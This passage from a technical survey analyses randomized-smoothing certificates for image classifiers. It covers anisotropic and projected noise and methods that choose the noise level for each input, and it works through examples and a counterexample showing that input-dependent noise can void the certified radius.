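These perturbations fill an ellipsoid. If the noise is independent across input coordinates, the ellipsoid's axes align with those coordinates, and the i-th axis has half-length σᵢΦ⁻¹(p_A). A certificate that also uses the runner-up's probability, p_B, has ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) in place of Φ⁻¹(p_A), as in the standard formula.

The ellipsoid is the largest region that can be certified from p_A alone. The rescaling is reversible, so the worst-case half-space for f̃ corresponds to a half-space for f, with a boundary perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ instead of δ. For every perturbation δ outside the ellipsoid, a classifier defined by such a half-space is consistent with the measured p_A, yet δ changes its smoothed prediction.

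*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves the same formula directly with half-spaces. There, the noise and the attack act on the parameters of an image transformation, such as the angle of rotation, rather than on the pixels. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) derive the ellipsoid for pixel perturbations from a bound on the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_A) in the rescaled coordinates.

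Certificates that use more information than p_A can also use unequal noise, because the rescaling argument works for any certificate that holds for every base classifier. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) gives one based on the mean and variance of the classifier's scores. Its certified region is an ellipsoid with the same shape as that of Eiras and colleagues, but scaled by a different factor. The region can be large even when the mean score is low, if the scores vary little under the noise.

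### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an input has two values, with noise spreads of 0.25 and 1, and p_A = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the certified region is an ellipse that extends 0.58 along the first axis and 2.33 along the second. The perturbation (0.3, 0.8) has length 0.85 and rescaled length √(1.2² + 0.8²) = 1.44, so it lies inside the ellipse. The shorter perturbation (0.6, 0) has rescaled length 2.4 and lies outside.

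The largest ball inside the ellipse has radius 0.58. In general, the certified L2 radius is

R = min(σᵢ) · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

so the smallest spread sets it. Round noise with σ = 0.25 and the same p_A would also give 0.58. The larger spread in the second direction makes the ellipse longer but adds nothing to the ball. It also leaves the sampling cap for 100,000 samples at 0.95, as for round noise with σ = 0.25.

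If the noise in different input values is correlated, the ellipsoid's axes no longer line up with the input axes. This could suit image classifiers better, since they rarely depend on single pixels. But the covariance matrix for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values has about 23 billion entries, or roughly 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Most methods therefore keep the noise independent and choose one spread per input value.

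### Other noise distributions and norms

Nothing in the rescaling argument depends on the noise being Gaussian. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, turn this into a general theorem for their system, UCAN. Suppose that noise ε with equal spread in every input value certifies all perturbations with ‖δ‖_p ≤ R(p_A, p_B), where ‖·‖_p is the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. Then for any invertible matrix S and any fixed vector μ, the noise Sε + μ certifies all perturbations with

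‖S⁻¹δ‖_p ≤ R(p_A′, p_B′),

where p_A′ and p_B′ are the class probabilities under the new noise.

The matrix S is a scaling matrix, although Hong and colleagues write it as Σ and call it a covariance matrix. If ε is standard normal, the covariance of the new noise is SSᵀ. For a standard deviation of 2 in one direction, the correct entry is therefore 2. Someone who entered the variance, 4, would claim a region twice as long in that direction as the proof allows.

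The shape of the region depends on the norm. It is a diamond in the L1 norm and a box in the L∞ norm. For example, if uniform noise between −1 and 1 is scaled by 0.25 in one direction and by 1 in the other, and p_A = 0.9, the corners of the diamond lie 0.2 and 0.8 from the input, because the unscaled noise certifies an L1 radius of 2(p_A − ½) = 0.8.

For each norm, Hong and colleagues obtain a certified radius by multiplying the radius for equal noise by the smallest spread. This is exact for L1 and L2 perturbations under Gaussian noise but too cautious for L∞. The corners of the largest cube inside the ellipsoid move every input value at once, so all the spreads matter, and the exact L∞ radius is

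Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_d²).

If a tenth of the values have spread 0.25 and the rest have spread 1, the L∞ radius is about 2.5 times what the smallest spread alone would give. Unequal noise can therefore increase the L∞ radius considerably even when the L2 radius stays the same, as long as p_A doesn't fall too much.

The theorem requires an invertible matrix, so the noise cannot have zero spread in any direction. Hong and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the diagonal where necessary. This keeps the guarantee valid, but if the constant is 0.01, the certified L2 radius cannot exceed about 0.04 with the usual number of samples.

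They also argue that their approach gives tighter certificates than the slope argument of Eiras and colleagues. This cannot be right for Gaussian noise, because both approaches give the same tight ellipsoid. In an earlier paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, Hong and Hong (2022) acknowledged that their Gaussian theory gives the same results as that of Eiras and colleagues.

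### What a fixed offset does

The vector μ in the theorem shifts all the noise by a fixed amount. It does not appear in the formula for the certified region because f(x + μ + ε) is the output of another base classifier, f(· + μ), under zero-mean noise, and the certificate holds for any base classifier.

The offset can still change p_A, because the noisy copies now surround x + μ instead of x. Suppose classes A and B meet at zero on a line, with A on the positive side, and σ = 1. An input of class A at 0.5 has p_A = 0.69 and a certified radius of 0.5. An offset of 1 raises p_A to 0.93 and the radius to 1.5. But the noisy copies of a class B input at −0.5 now surround 0.5, so the smoothed classifier assigns that input to A and certifies this wrong answer with radius 0.5.

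A fixed offset thus moves every decision boundary by the same amount, which helps inputs on one side and harms those on the other. It could correct a systematic error, such as one caused by training the classifier on darker images than it later receives. But if the base classifier trains together with the offset, the offset adds little, because the network can learn almost any fixed shift by itself. Hong and Hong want offsets that move each input toward the center of its class, so the offset has to depend on the input.

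### When unequal noise helps

A flat decision boundary at distance 0.5 from the input shows what unequal noise can and cannot achieve. The table compares different noise spreads perpendicular and parallel to the boundary.

| Spread toward boundary | Spread parallel to boundary | p_A | Reach toward boundary | Reach parallel to boundary | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
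| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.691 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The classifier ignores movement parallel to the boundary, so noise in that direction never changes its answer. Shifting noise from the perpendicular direction to the parallel one raises p_A from 0.841 in the second row to 0.977 in the third. The certified region becomes four times as long parallel to the boundary, but it still extends only 0.5 toward the boundary, which is the direction an attacker would take to change the prediction. In the last row the larger noise is perpendicular to the boundary, and the L2 radius falls to a quarter of the true distance.

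For more complicated classifiers, it helps to split noise with spreads 0.25 and 1 into extra noise along the second axis followed by round noise with σ = 0.25. The new p_A is then the top-class probability under the round noise, averaged over points scattered along the second axis. It exceeds its value under round noise alone only if the top class is, on average, more likely at those points than at x, which can happen if x lies next to a small pocket of errors. Well inside a class, the extra noise usually lowers p_A or leaves it unchanged.

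The extra noise leaves the smallest spread unchanged, so the L2 radius rises only when p_A does. With a fixed base classifier, unequal noise will therefore seldom certify a larger ball than round noise at the smallest spread. The smoothed classifier can classify many more inputs correctly with unequal noise than with round noise at a higher level, but its L2 radius is then Φ⁻¹(p_A) multiplied by a smaller spread. Training on unequal noise could also produce a better base classifier, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

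The longer region is useful when the attacker can change some inputs more easily than others. In spam detection, for example, a sender can freely alter some features of a message, but changing others would defeat its purpose. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) defines perturbations that reflect this difference and smooths a spam detector with Gaussian noise of a matching shape. Noise with unequal spreads certified more messages than noise with equal spreads. For a detector trained on uniform perturbations, between 51% and 66% of the messages passed certification, depending on the method. The covariance in these tests is indexed by class, so the guarantee extends to a deployed filter only if the filter uses the same covariance for every message.

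### Choosing the spreads for a whole data set

One set of spreads works well for all inputs only if the classifier is insensitive to roughly the same directions everywhere. Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed choice can do much worse than round noise. In their two-dimensional example, a curved boundary separates the classes. The boundary bends around one input, where the best region is close to a circle, while another input has room for a long ellipse. Noise shaped for the second input would reduce the certified region at the first.

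Eiras and colleagues also examined one CIFAR-10 image along the directions in which the class score curves most and least. In the plane of the two most curved directions, the best ball was nearly as good as the best ellipsoid, but in a plane of the most and least curved directions, the ellipsoid extended much further. They conclude that the shape should be fitted to each input separately, which requires additional steps to keep the guarantee valid.

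Hong and Hong also fit the spreads to each image, using a small network that maps the image to a spread and an offset for every pixel. During training, a penalty keeps the smallest spread close to a target such as 0.25, since only the smallest spread enters their formula for the radius. Because the noise is fitted to each image, their large improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are little evidence of how well noise with one shape for all images would work.

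Hong and colleagues test two methods that do use the same noise for every input. One sets the spreads by hand, on the assumption that the center of an image matters most. At position (a, b), measured from the center, the spread is

σ(a, b) = κ‖(a, b)‖_p² + ι,

where ι is the spread at the center and κ controls how quickly it grows toward the edges. The distance can be the L1, L2 or L∞ norm, which gives contours shaped like diamonds, circles or squares. For comparison with round noise at σ = 1, they rescale the pattern so that the spreads average about 1.

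The other method learns the spreads from the training set. A network with five linear layers, trained together with the classifier, receives a constant input, so the spread and offset it returns for each pixel don't depend on the image. The training objective rewards correct answers on noisy images and either a large minimum spread or a large average spread. The printed formula reverses the sign of the term for correct answers. The noise is fixed after training, so the transformation theorem applies directly.

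In Gaussian L2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned spreads improved certified accuracy by radius only modestly. The hand-made pattern improved it slightly at best and lowered it on CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with the formula for the L2 radius. If the average spread is 1 and the spread at the center is 0.5, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify falls from 3.8 to 1.9. Hong and colleagues similarly explain that reducing the smallest spread makes predictions more accurate but reduces the radius.

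The comparison also has only one baseline, round noise at σ = 1. Any improvement at small radii may come partly from lower noise at the center rather than from the noise's shape, since Cohen and colleagues also certified more images at small radii when they used lower round noise. Round noise at the smallest learned spread would have been a more informative baseline.

The certified regions grew much more by volume. Hong and colleagues use the geometric mean of the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes as the measure, which equals the radius for a ball. On MNIST, the learned noise raised this mean to as much as 6. Φ⁻¹(p_A) cannot exceed 3.8 in these tests, so reaching 6 requires the spreads of the noise to have a geometric mean of at least 1.6. Handwritten digits suit the method because the edges of the images are almost always black and a classifier can ignore them.

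On ImageNet, both methods increased the volume moderately, but the learned noise showed no clear region of low spread. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the images, in which no one area always matters. On CIFAR-10, they report significant improvements for other noise distributions and for L1 and L∞ perturbations, but plot these as curves without exact figures. The paper's headline improvement of up to 182.6% comes from noise that a network chooses for each image.

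### Removing directions before smoothing

If a classifier ignored some direction completely, the noise in that direction could be arbitrarily large, and the ellipsoid would be unbounded along it. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) reach this limit in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* by removing directions from the input before smoothing.

They compute the principal components of the training images and keep the first k of them. If U is the matrix whose columns are these k directions, the method replaces an image x by the k numbers Uᵀx. It adds round noise to these numbers, turns the result back into an image by multiplying by U, and gives this image to the base classifier. If the standard certificate gives a radius R for the k numbers, the prediction stays the same for every perturbation with

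‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder with radius R in the kept directions and unlimited extent in the removed ones. It equals the ellipsoid for a spread of σ in the kept directions and infinity in the others. The guarantee holds for any base classifier, because the projection deletes the removed directions before the image reaches the classifier.

The method relies on the removed directions carrying little useful information. In CIFAR-10, 620 of the 3,072 components account for 99% of the variance between images. With 450 components, the smoothed classifier got 85.8% of images right, compared with 87.8% for standard smoothing. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it got 91.4% right with 150 components, compared with 92.6% for standard smoothing. Pfrommer and colleagues recommend keeping enough components to explain 95 to 99% of the variance, because keeping far fewer blurs the images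 too much.

With the projection, certified perturbations can be much larger than R if they lie mostly in the removed directions. The projection does not by itself increase the certified L2 radius, because an attacker can still move within the kept directions. The radii in the projected space were similar to those of standard smoothing.

Attacks on unprotected networks can use these directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network that had trained on noisy images but did not average over noisy copies. The attack could change only the components with the lowest variance. With an L∞ limit roughly four times as large, it succeeded about as often as an unrestricted attack, and it was far more successful than random noise of the same size. People could still easily recognize the altered images. A classifier that projects out these components returns the same answer with or without such an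 attack.

To compare the cylinder with a ball, Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part that consists of valid images, those whose pixel values lie in the allowed range. They place this range between −½ and ½, so the valid images form a cube of side 1. The volume is then at least

[π^(k/2) / Γ(k/2 + 1)] · R^k · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−k),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first two factors are the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius R. The last is a lower bound on the volume of a slice through the cube in the removed directions. The number t measures how far this slice is from the center of the cube. It is the smallest L∞ norm that one can reach from x by moving in the removed directions.

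A larger R increases the ball but weakens the bound on the slices, so the procedure may use a smaller radius than the one it has certified. The best radius is at most k/(2d), which is 0.073 for 450 components on CIFAR-10. Two images with the same t and certified radii of 0.1 and 1.0 therefore receive the same volume bound. When the certified radius is above this limit, the reported volumes depend on the number of removed directions and the position of the image in the cube, but not on how stable the prediction is.

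The median volume on CIFAR-10 was 10^−3175 for projected smoothing and 10^−4377 for standard smoothing. In 3,072 dimensions, this ratio of 10^1202 corresponds to a ball with about 2.5 times the radius. On SVHN, where the method removes more directions, the equivalent radius is about 7.6 times as large.

Checking whether a perturbation lies in the cylinder only requires computing a projection and a length. The volume bound requires solving an optimization problem for t, which took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 19 seconds per SVHN image. For ImageNet, this problem did not fit into the memory available to Pfrommer and colleagues. They expect even larger gains in volume there but have not measured them.

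## Choosing a noise level for each input

Noise that is the same for every input has to be a compromise between inputs, and choosing the noise after seeing the input avoids this. In the simplest version the noise stays round and only its level changes. For each input x, one looks for

σ*(x) = the value of σ that maximizes σΦ⁻¹(p_A(x, σ)),

where p_A(x, σ) is the top-class probability at x under noise level σ. More noise raises the first factor but usually lowers the second.

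Three methods from 2020 and 2021 solve this problem or its counterpart for ellipsoids. They then apply the standard certificate with the noise chosen for x, as if a perturbed input would receive the same noise. In general it would not, so the gains the papers report, described below, may not hold for the deployed classifier.

### An input between two boundaries

Suppose the base classifier returns class A between two parallel flat boundaries and class B outside them. The input x is at distance 1 from each boundary, so p_A(x, σ) = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. The table gives the certified radius computed from the exact probability and from a typical sample of 100,000 noisy copies of x.

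| σ | p_A | Radius, exact probability | Radius, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.9999994 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.9991 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

If the class probabilities are known exactly, less noise is always better here, and the radius approaches 1 as σ shrinks. When they are estimated from samples, the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so it is only 0.38 at σ = 0.1, even though every noisy copy is classified as A. The best noise level is therefore intermediate, at about 0.3.

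The best σ depends on both the classifier and the certificate. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifier's prediction changes only after a shift of about 0.93, but the standard certificate gives a radius of 0.48 because its worst case puts all the errors on one side of x. The gradient certificate would give 0.93, because its worst case is this symmetric slab itself. High noise would then reduce the certified radius much less.

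If the boundaries lay at distance 3, every σ and every radius in the table would triple. The best noise level would be 0.9, with a radius of about 2.7, while σ = 0.3 could certify at most 1.14. For an input at distance 0.5 from both boundaries, the best noise level is 0.15. At σ = 0.9, only 42% of that input's noisy copies would be classified as A, so the smoothed classifier would return B.

As σ shrinks, the exact radius approaches the distance from x to the nearest region where the base classifier errs. For ordinary neural networks, this region is often very close to x. Larger noise averages over small pockets of errors, so it can increase the radius even when sampling is not the limiting factor.

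Choosing σ to maximize the certified radius can also select the wrong class. At σ = 4 in the example, 80% of the noisy copies fall in class B, which gives B a certified radius of 3.4, far larger than class A can reach at any noise level. A search that accepts whichever class is most common among the noisy copies would choose a high σ and return B, although x lies in the middle of class A. The search therefore has to hold the class fixed or limit σ.

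### How the best level varies between images

Sun and colleagues used a single pretrained base classifier and found that the best σ still varied between CIFAR-10 images, so the variation comes from the images, not from differences in training. They also plotted certified radius against σ for five images and used the curves to criticize a simpler rule, which takes the largest σ that still certifies the input. The radius can peak at a lower σ, so this rule often gives a smaller radius than it could.

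The formula explains the general shape of these curves. At low noise, all the copies receive the same label, and the radius rises along the cap of 3.8σ. Once errors appear, the curve bends below this line and reaches zero when p_A falls to one half. In the two-boundary example, this happens at σ = 1.48. The noise level at which errors appear depends on the image.

*Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes three CIFAR-10 images tested on a network trained at σ = 1. The first image's certified radius kept growing as the smoothing noise rose from σ = 0.25 to 1. The second's radius was largest at about 0.85. The network classified the third correctly only below about 0.6, and its radius was largest at 0.25, the lowest level tested.

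The best single noise level for all images can differ from the level used in training. In the same paper, the network that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.5 had its largest average certified radius at σ of about 0.43, and another network trained at σ = 1 had its largest at about 0.90. These average radii were only very slightly larger than those at the training levels, so retuning one common level cannot explain much of the gain from choosing a level for each image.

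### Gradient ascent on the noise level

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, optimize σ while keeping the network's weights fixed. They start from the noise level used in training and repeatedly move σ in the direction that increases an estimate of the radius. To compute this estimate, they average the class scores over noisy copies of the input and put the two highest averages into the radius formula that includes the runner-up class.

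A naive estimate of the derivative with respect to σ is very noisy, because changing σ changes the distribution of the samples. Alfarra and colleagues avoid this with the reparameterization trick, which draws standard Gaussian noise ε̂ and scales it by σ to get ε = σε̂. The random draw no longer depends on σ, so back-propagation can compute how the scores at x + σε̂ change with σ. This requires numerical scores and access to the network's gradients, so the search cannot treat the network as a black box.

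Back-propagation cannot bound a gradient, but here it is used only to search for a good σ. The search can be crude because the standard procedure then computes the radius from 100,000 fresh samples. In most experiments, the search uses one noisy copy per step, so it applies Φ⁻¹ to that copy's scores instead of to an average. This changes the objective and may give a worse σ, but it does not bias the final estimate of p_A.

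The formal problem fixes the class as the one the network predicts at the starting σ, so an exact solution could never give a smaller radius than the starting σ does. But the printed algorithm recomputes the leading class at every step, so it can fail in the way described above. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise, accuracy at radius zero fell from 79.9% to 77.2%. An exact search with a fixed class would have prevented this drop.

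The method can also choose noise levels during training. For each image in a batch, it updates σ by gradient ascent, starting from the value found in the previous epoch, and then passes the image and its σ to any existing training routine. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian-noise training, Alfarra and colleagues trained for 50 epochs at a fixed σ and then 150 epochs with one update of σ per epoch. On ImageNet they fine-tuned existing networks for 30 epochs.

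They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They trained the networks with Gaussian noise, with SmoothAdv, which uses adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and with MACER, which rewards a large certified radius. Each table cell lists the results for fixed noise, for σ chosen only at certification, and for σ chosen in training as well. Certified accuracy is a percentage, and each radius uses the training noise level that gave the best result. The average radius counts misclassified images as having radius zero.

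| Data | Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 40.1 / 47.8 / 50.4 | 20.2 / 27.6 / 29.1 | 0.59 / 0.78 / 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 46.7 / 52.1 / 52.8 | 26.5 / 30.6 / 30.8 | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 43.6 / 52.3 / 52.7 | 26.6 / 30.8 / 31.7 | 0.70 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 49.0 / 53.6 / 58.4 | 37.4 / 42.0 / 41.8 | 1.10 / 1.26 / 1.32 |
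| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 54.6 / 57.4 / 58.8 | 42.2 / 47.0 / 48.2 | 1.29 / 1.45 / 1.51 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from choosing σ at certification, which needs no retraining. Training with individual levels adds more on ImageNet, at least at radius 0.5. The abstract gives the improvements over the strongest baseline at this radius as 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. In the table, the improvements over that baseline, SmoothAdv, are 6.1 and 4.2 percentage points.

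The comparison favors the new method in two ways. Alfarra and colleagues also tuned the number of search steps, a setting that fixed noise doesn't have. On CIFAR-10, the fixed levels stop at 0.5, which is too low to certify a radius of 2, whereas the search can raise σ above 0.5. At radius 1.5, Cohen and colleagues' larger network with a fixed σ of 1.00 certified 14% of images, while the Gaussian-noise network with σ chosen in both training and certification certified 8.8%.

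The same search works for L1 perturbations with uniform noise between −λ and λ, where it maximizes λ(p_A − p_B). Choosing λ for each image raised certified accuracy at L1 radius 0.5 from 75% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 70% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, fixed noise certified 63% of images at radius 0.75 but none at radius 1, which suggests a cap on the radius it can certify. With λ chosen for each image, 46% had a certified radius of at least 1.

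### Searching a list of levels

Insta-RS replaces gradient ascent with a search over 16 noise levels, σ = 0.25√k for k from 1 to 16. The levels are equally spaced in variance because the variances of independent Gaussian noise add, so smoothing an already smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 moves it up one level. The steps in σ are large at first (0.25 to 0.35) and small near the top (0.97 to 1). *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) points out that even the closest two levels differ by about 3%, whereas gradient ascent can choose any value.

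For each level it tries, the search averages the network's scores over 500 noisy copies and computes an approximate radius from the highest average. It runs once upward from the lowest level and once downward from the highest, stops each run when the next step would reduce the radius, and keeps the better result. The search could miss a high peak in the middle if the radius also has smaller peaks near both ends, but in a test on CIFAR-10 it reached an average certified radius of 1.087, compared with 1.085 for trying all 16 levels. It needed 7.6 steps per image on average.

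Chen and colleagues first applied the search to existing networks, using 500 test images from each data set. On CIFAR-10 the average certified radius rose from 0.555 to 0.634 for Cohen and colleagues' network trained at σ = 0.5, from 0.793 to 0.834 for MACER and from 0.811 to 0.836 for SmoothAdv. On ImageNet it rose from 0.863 to 0.889 for Cohen and colleagues' network and from 1.003 to 1.056 for SmoothAdv.

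Some of these averages obscure losses at small radii. For Cohen and colleagues' networks, accuracy at radius zero fell from 66.8% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 44% to 32% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network also certified fewer images at radius 1 (25% instead of 33%) but more at radius 3 (20% instead of 11%). The true class is unknown at test time, so the search scores each noise level using whichever class leads at that level. For some images, it probably chose a high noise level because a wrong class had a larger radius there.

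Their training method is meant to prevent this loss. Every training image starts at σ = 0.25. Every ten epochs, the method raises an image's noise one level if the smoothed network classifies the image correctly at both the current and next levels and the radius would grow. It lowers the noise one level if the network misclassifies the image at the current level. The printed algorithm swaps the minimum and maximum that should keep σ within its range. After 150 epochs, the method fine-tunes the network for another 150 epochs with each image's σ fixed.

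With SmoothAdv in both stages, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had an average certified radius of 1.087 and an accuracy of 70.1% at radius zero. The existing SmoothAdv network, trained and tested at σ = 1, had 0.811 and 46.4%. At radius 1, certified accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 30.6% for the existing network. Much of this improvement came from also adapting the size of the adversarial perturbations in training, which the method sets to 2σ for each image. When Chen and colleagues used a size of 2 for every image, the average radius fell to 0.898 and the accuracy at radius zero to 49.0%.

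A concurrent method by Wang and colleagues, which chooses each image's σ by trying every level, had nearly the same average radius, 1.083, but an accuracy of only 50.6% at radius zero. It also took 33 hours to assign noise levels to the training images, compared with about two hours for Insta-RS. Chen and colleagues withdrew their paper in September 2021, saying they planned to rewrite the text and proofs and add experiments, so these results come from a version they no longer fully endorse.

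### Fitting an ellipsoid to each input

ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, chooses a separate spread for every input value. Since an ellipsoid has no single radius, the method maximizes its volume. With spreads σ₁, …, σ_d, it aims to

maximize Φ⁻¹(p_A) · (σ₁ · … · σ_d)^(1/d)

subject to min(σᵢ) · Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≥ R_round.

The objective is the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's half-lengths. R_round is the largest radius that Alfarra and colleagues' search finds for x with round noise. The left side of the constraint is the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, so the constraint guarantees that the ellipsoid contains the ball of radius R_round. Without it, the optimization could make the ellipsoid very long in directions where perturbations are harmless while shrinking it in the direction where they do the most harm.

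This constrained problem is hard to solve, so ANCER solves a relaxed version. It adds a multiple of min(σᵢ)Φ⁻¹(p_A) to the objective and requires only that no spread fall below the best round σ. The ellipsoid is then no longer guaranteed to contain the ball, because p_A can fall. If the smallest spread stays at 0.25 while p_A drops from 0.99 to 0.9, the radius of the inner ball shrinks from 0.58 to 0.32.

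The search starts from the best round σ and takes 100 steps, each with 100 noisy copies, again using the reparameterization trick. It runs only at test time, on networks already trained with round noise. On the hardware Eiras and colleagues used, certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds with fixed noise, 136 with round noise chosen for each image and 147 with ANCER. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ResNet-18 network, the same three methods took 1.6, 1.8 and 2.7 seconds.

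The experiments used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images, with 100,000 samples per certificate. Each table cell gives results for fixed noise, isotropic noise chosen for each image, and ANCER, in that order. The last column gives ANCER's average geometric mean of the half-lengths.

| Data | Training | Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 (%) | Average L2 radius | Average geometric mean |
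|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 51 / 62 / 77 | 0.72 / 1.12 / 1.45 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 55 / 63 / 73 | 0.83 / 1.01 / 1.22 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 59 / 66 / 67 | 0.97 / 1.01 / 1.14 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 56 / 59 / 70 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 1.81 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 59 / 62 / 66 | 1.29 / 1.43 / 1.81 | 1.97 |

The large gains in L2 radius are surprising, because only the smallest spread counts toward this radius, and a search over round noise maximizes it directly. Eiras and colleagues say the reason is not immediately clear. Most likely, the round search stopped well short of the best σ. Alfarra and colleagues had found that certified accuracy kept improving with more search steps, and ANCER in effect continues their search with far more samples per step.

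The last column supports this explanation. For any single image, the geometric mean divided by the L2 radius equals the typical spread divided by the smallest one. The average geometric mean is only about 1.09 times the average L2 radius on ImageNet and 1.2 to 1.3 times on CIFAR-10, so the chosen noise is close to round. Most of the gain in L2 radius therefore probably comes from raising all the spreads together, although many small differences between pixels could also raise p_A. A search restricted to round noise, with the same number of steps and samples, would separate the two effects.

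By contrast, with uniform noise and L1 perturbations on ImageNet, ANCER left the average L1 radius almost unchanged, at 0.730 instead of 0.729, but raised the corresponding measure of volume to 1.513. There the method met its objective by extending the region in other directions while leaving its smallest radius about the same.

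## Why input-dependent noise can void the certificate

Alfarra et al., Chen et al. and Eiras et al. compute each certified radius as if the noise chosen for an input stayed the same when the input changed. But without further measures, the deployed classifier chooses new noise for every input, including attacked images.

### Two classifiers that agree at the certified input

Write g(x, σ) for the class that the base classifier f returns most often on copies of x with noise level σ. If σ is fixed, this is an ordinary smoothed classifier. With input-dependent noise, the deployed classifier is

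h(x) = g(x, σ(x)).

Suppose the method chooses the noise level σ₀ = σ(x₀) to certify an input x₀. The certificate applies to the classifier g(x, σ₀), which uses σ₀ at every input x. The deployed classifier, g(x, σ(x)), also uses σ₀ at x₀, so both return the same class with the same top-class probability there. At a perturbed input x₀ + δ, the certified classifier still uses σ₀, while the deployed one uses σ(x₀ + δ).

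To apply the certificate to the deployed classifier, one has to reason as follows:

1. At x₀, with noise level σ₀, the base classifier returns class A with probability at least p_A.
2. The classifier with fixed level σ₀ therefore returns A at every point within σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) of x₀.
3. At all these points, the deployed classifier returns the same class as the one with fixed level σ₀.
4. The deployed classifier therefore returns A at all these points.

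The first premise is a measurement, and it holds with the usual confidence because the methods draw fresh samples after choosing σ₀. The second is the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which is true for every noise level, however it was chosen. Nothing in the procedure supports the third. In standard smoothing, the two classifiers are the same function, so this premise doesn't need to be stated. Once σ varies, the premise becomes an assumption about both the rule σ(x) and the base classifier, and drawing more samples at x₀ cannot confirm it. Sun and colleagues prove that the conclusion holds wherever σ(x) is constant throughout the ball, and the known repairs aim to make it constant there.

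The gap also changes what certified accuracy means. A result such as "52% at radius 0.5" normally describes one classifier tested on thousands of images. If every image has its own σ₀, each image's certified radius applies to a different fixed-noise classifier, and there may be no single classifier with the reported certified accuracy.

### A counterexample in 3,072 dimensions

The third premise can fail even when the noise levels at two neighboring points differ by only 10%. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and the base classifier returns B within a distance of 26.3 from x₀ and A everywhere else.

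Noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so almost every noisy copy of x₀ lands outside the ball and receives A. The squared length of the noise divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 3,072 degrees of freedom. A copy lands inside the ball if this quantity is below 26.3²/0.25, or about 2,767, and the probability of that is about 0.00003. So p_A is about 0.99997, and the certified radius is 2.01. In a sample of 100,000 copies, about three would typically receive B, and the procedure would certify a radius of about 1.8.

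Suppose the rule assigns σ = 0.45 to a point x₁ at distance 0.001 from x₀. The noise at x₁ has a typical length of 24.9, so almost every noisy copy lands inside the ball. A copy receives A only if the chi-squared quantity exceeds 26.3²/0.2025, or about 3,416, which happens with probability about 0.00001. The deployed classifier therefore returns B at x₁, although x₁ lies deep inside the region where the certificate guarantees A.

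The attacker doesn't have to stay that close. A shift of length 2 adds only about 4 to the squared distance between a noisy copy and x₀. At σ = 0.45 this squared distance is typically 622, and the copy leaves the ball only if it reaches 692. So any point within the certified radius receives B if the rule assigns it the level 0.45.

The table shows what happens at x₀ itself as the noise level changes, with radii computed from exact probabilities.

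| Noise level σ | Typical distance of noisy copies from x₀ | Share of copies receiving A | Smoothed answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 24.9 | 0.001% | B | 1.91 |
| 0.46 | 25.5 | 0.7% | B | 1.14 |
| 0.47 | 26.1 | 22% | B | 0.36 |
| 0.48 | 26.6 | 81% | A | 0.43 |
| 0.49 | 27.2 | 99.3% | A | 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 27.7 | 99.997% | A | 2.01 |

Every radius here is correct for a classifier that uses the stated σ at all inputs. At σ = 0.5 the true radius is infinite, because moving the input away from x₀ only moves more noisy copies out of the ball. The guarantee fails when the deployed classifier takes σ from one row of the table at x₀ and from another row at nearby inputs. Lowering σ from 0.5 to about 0.475, a drop of 5%, is enough to change the answer.

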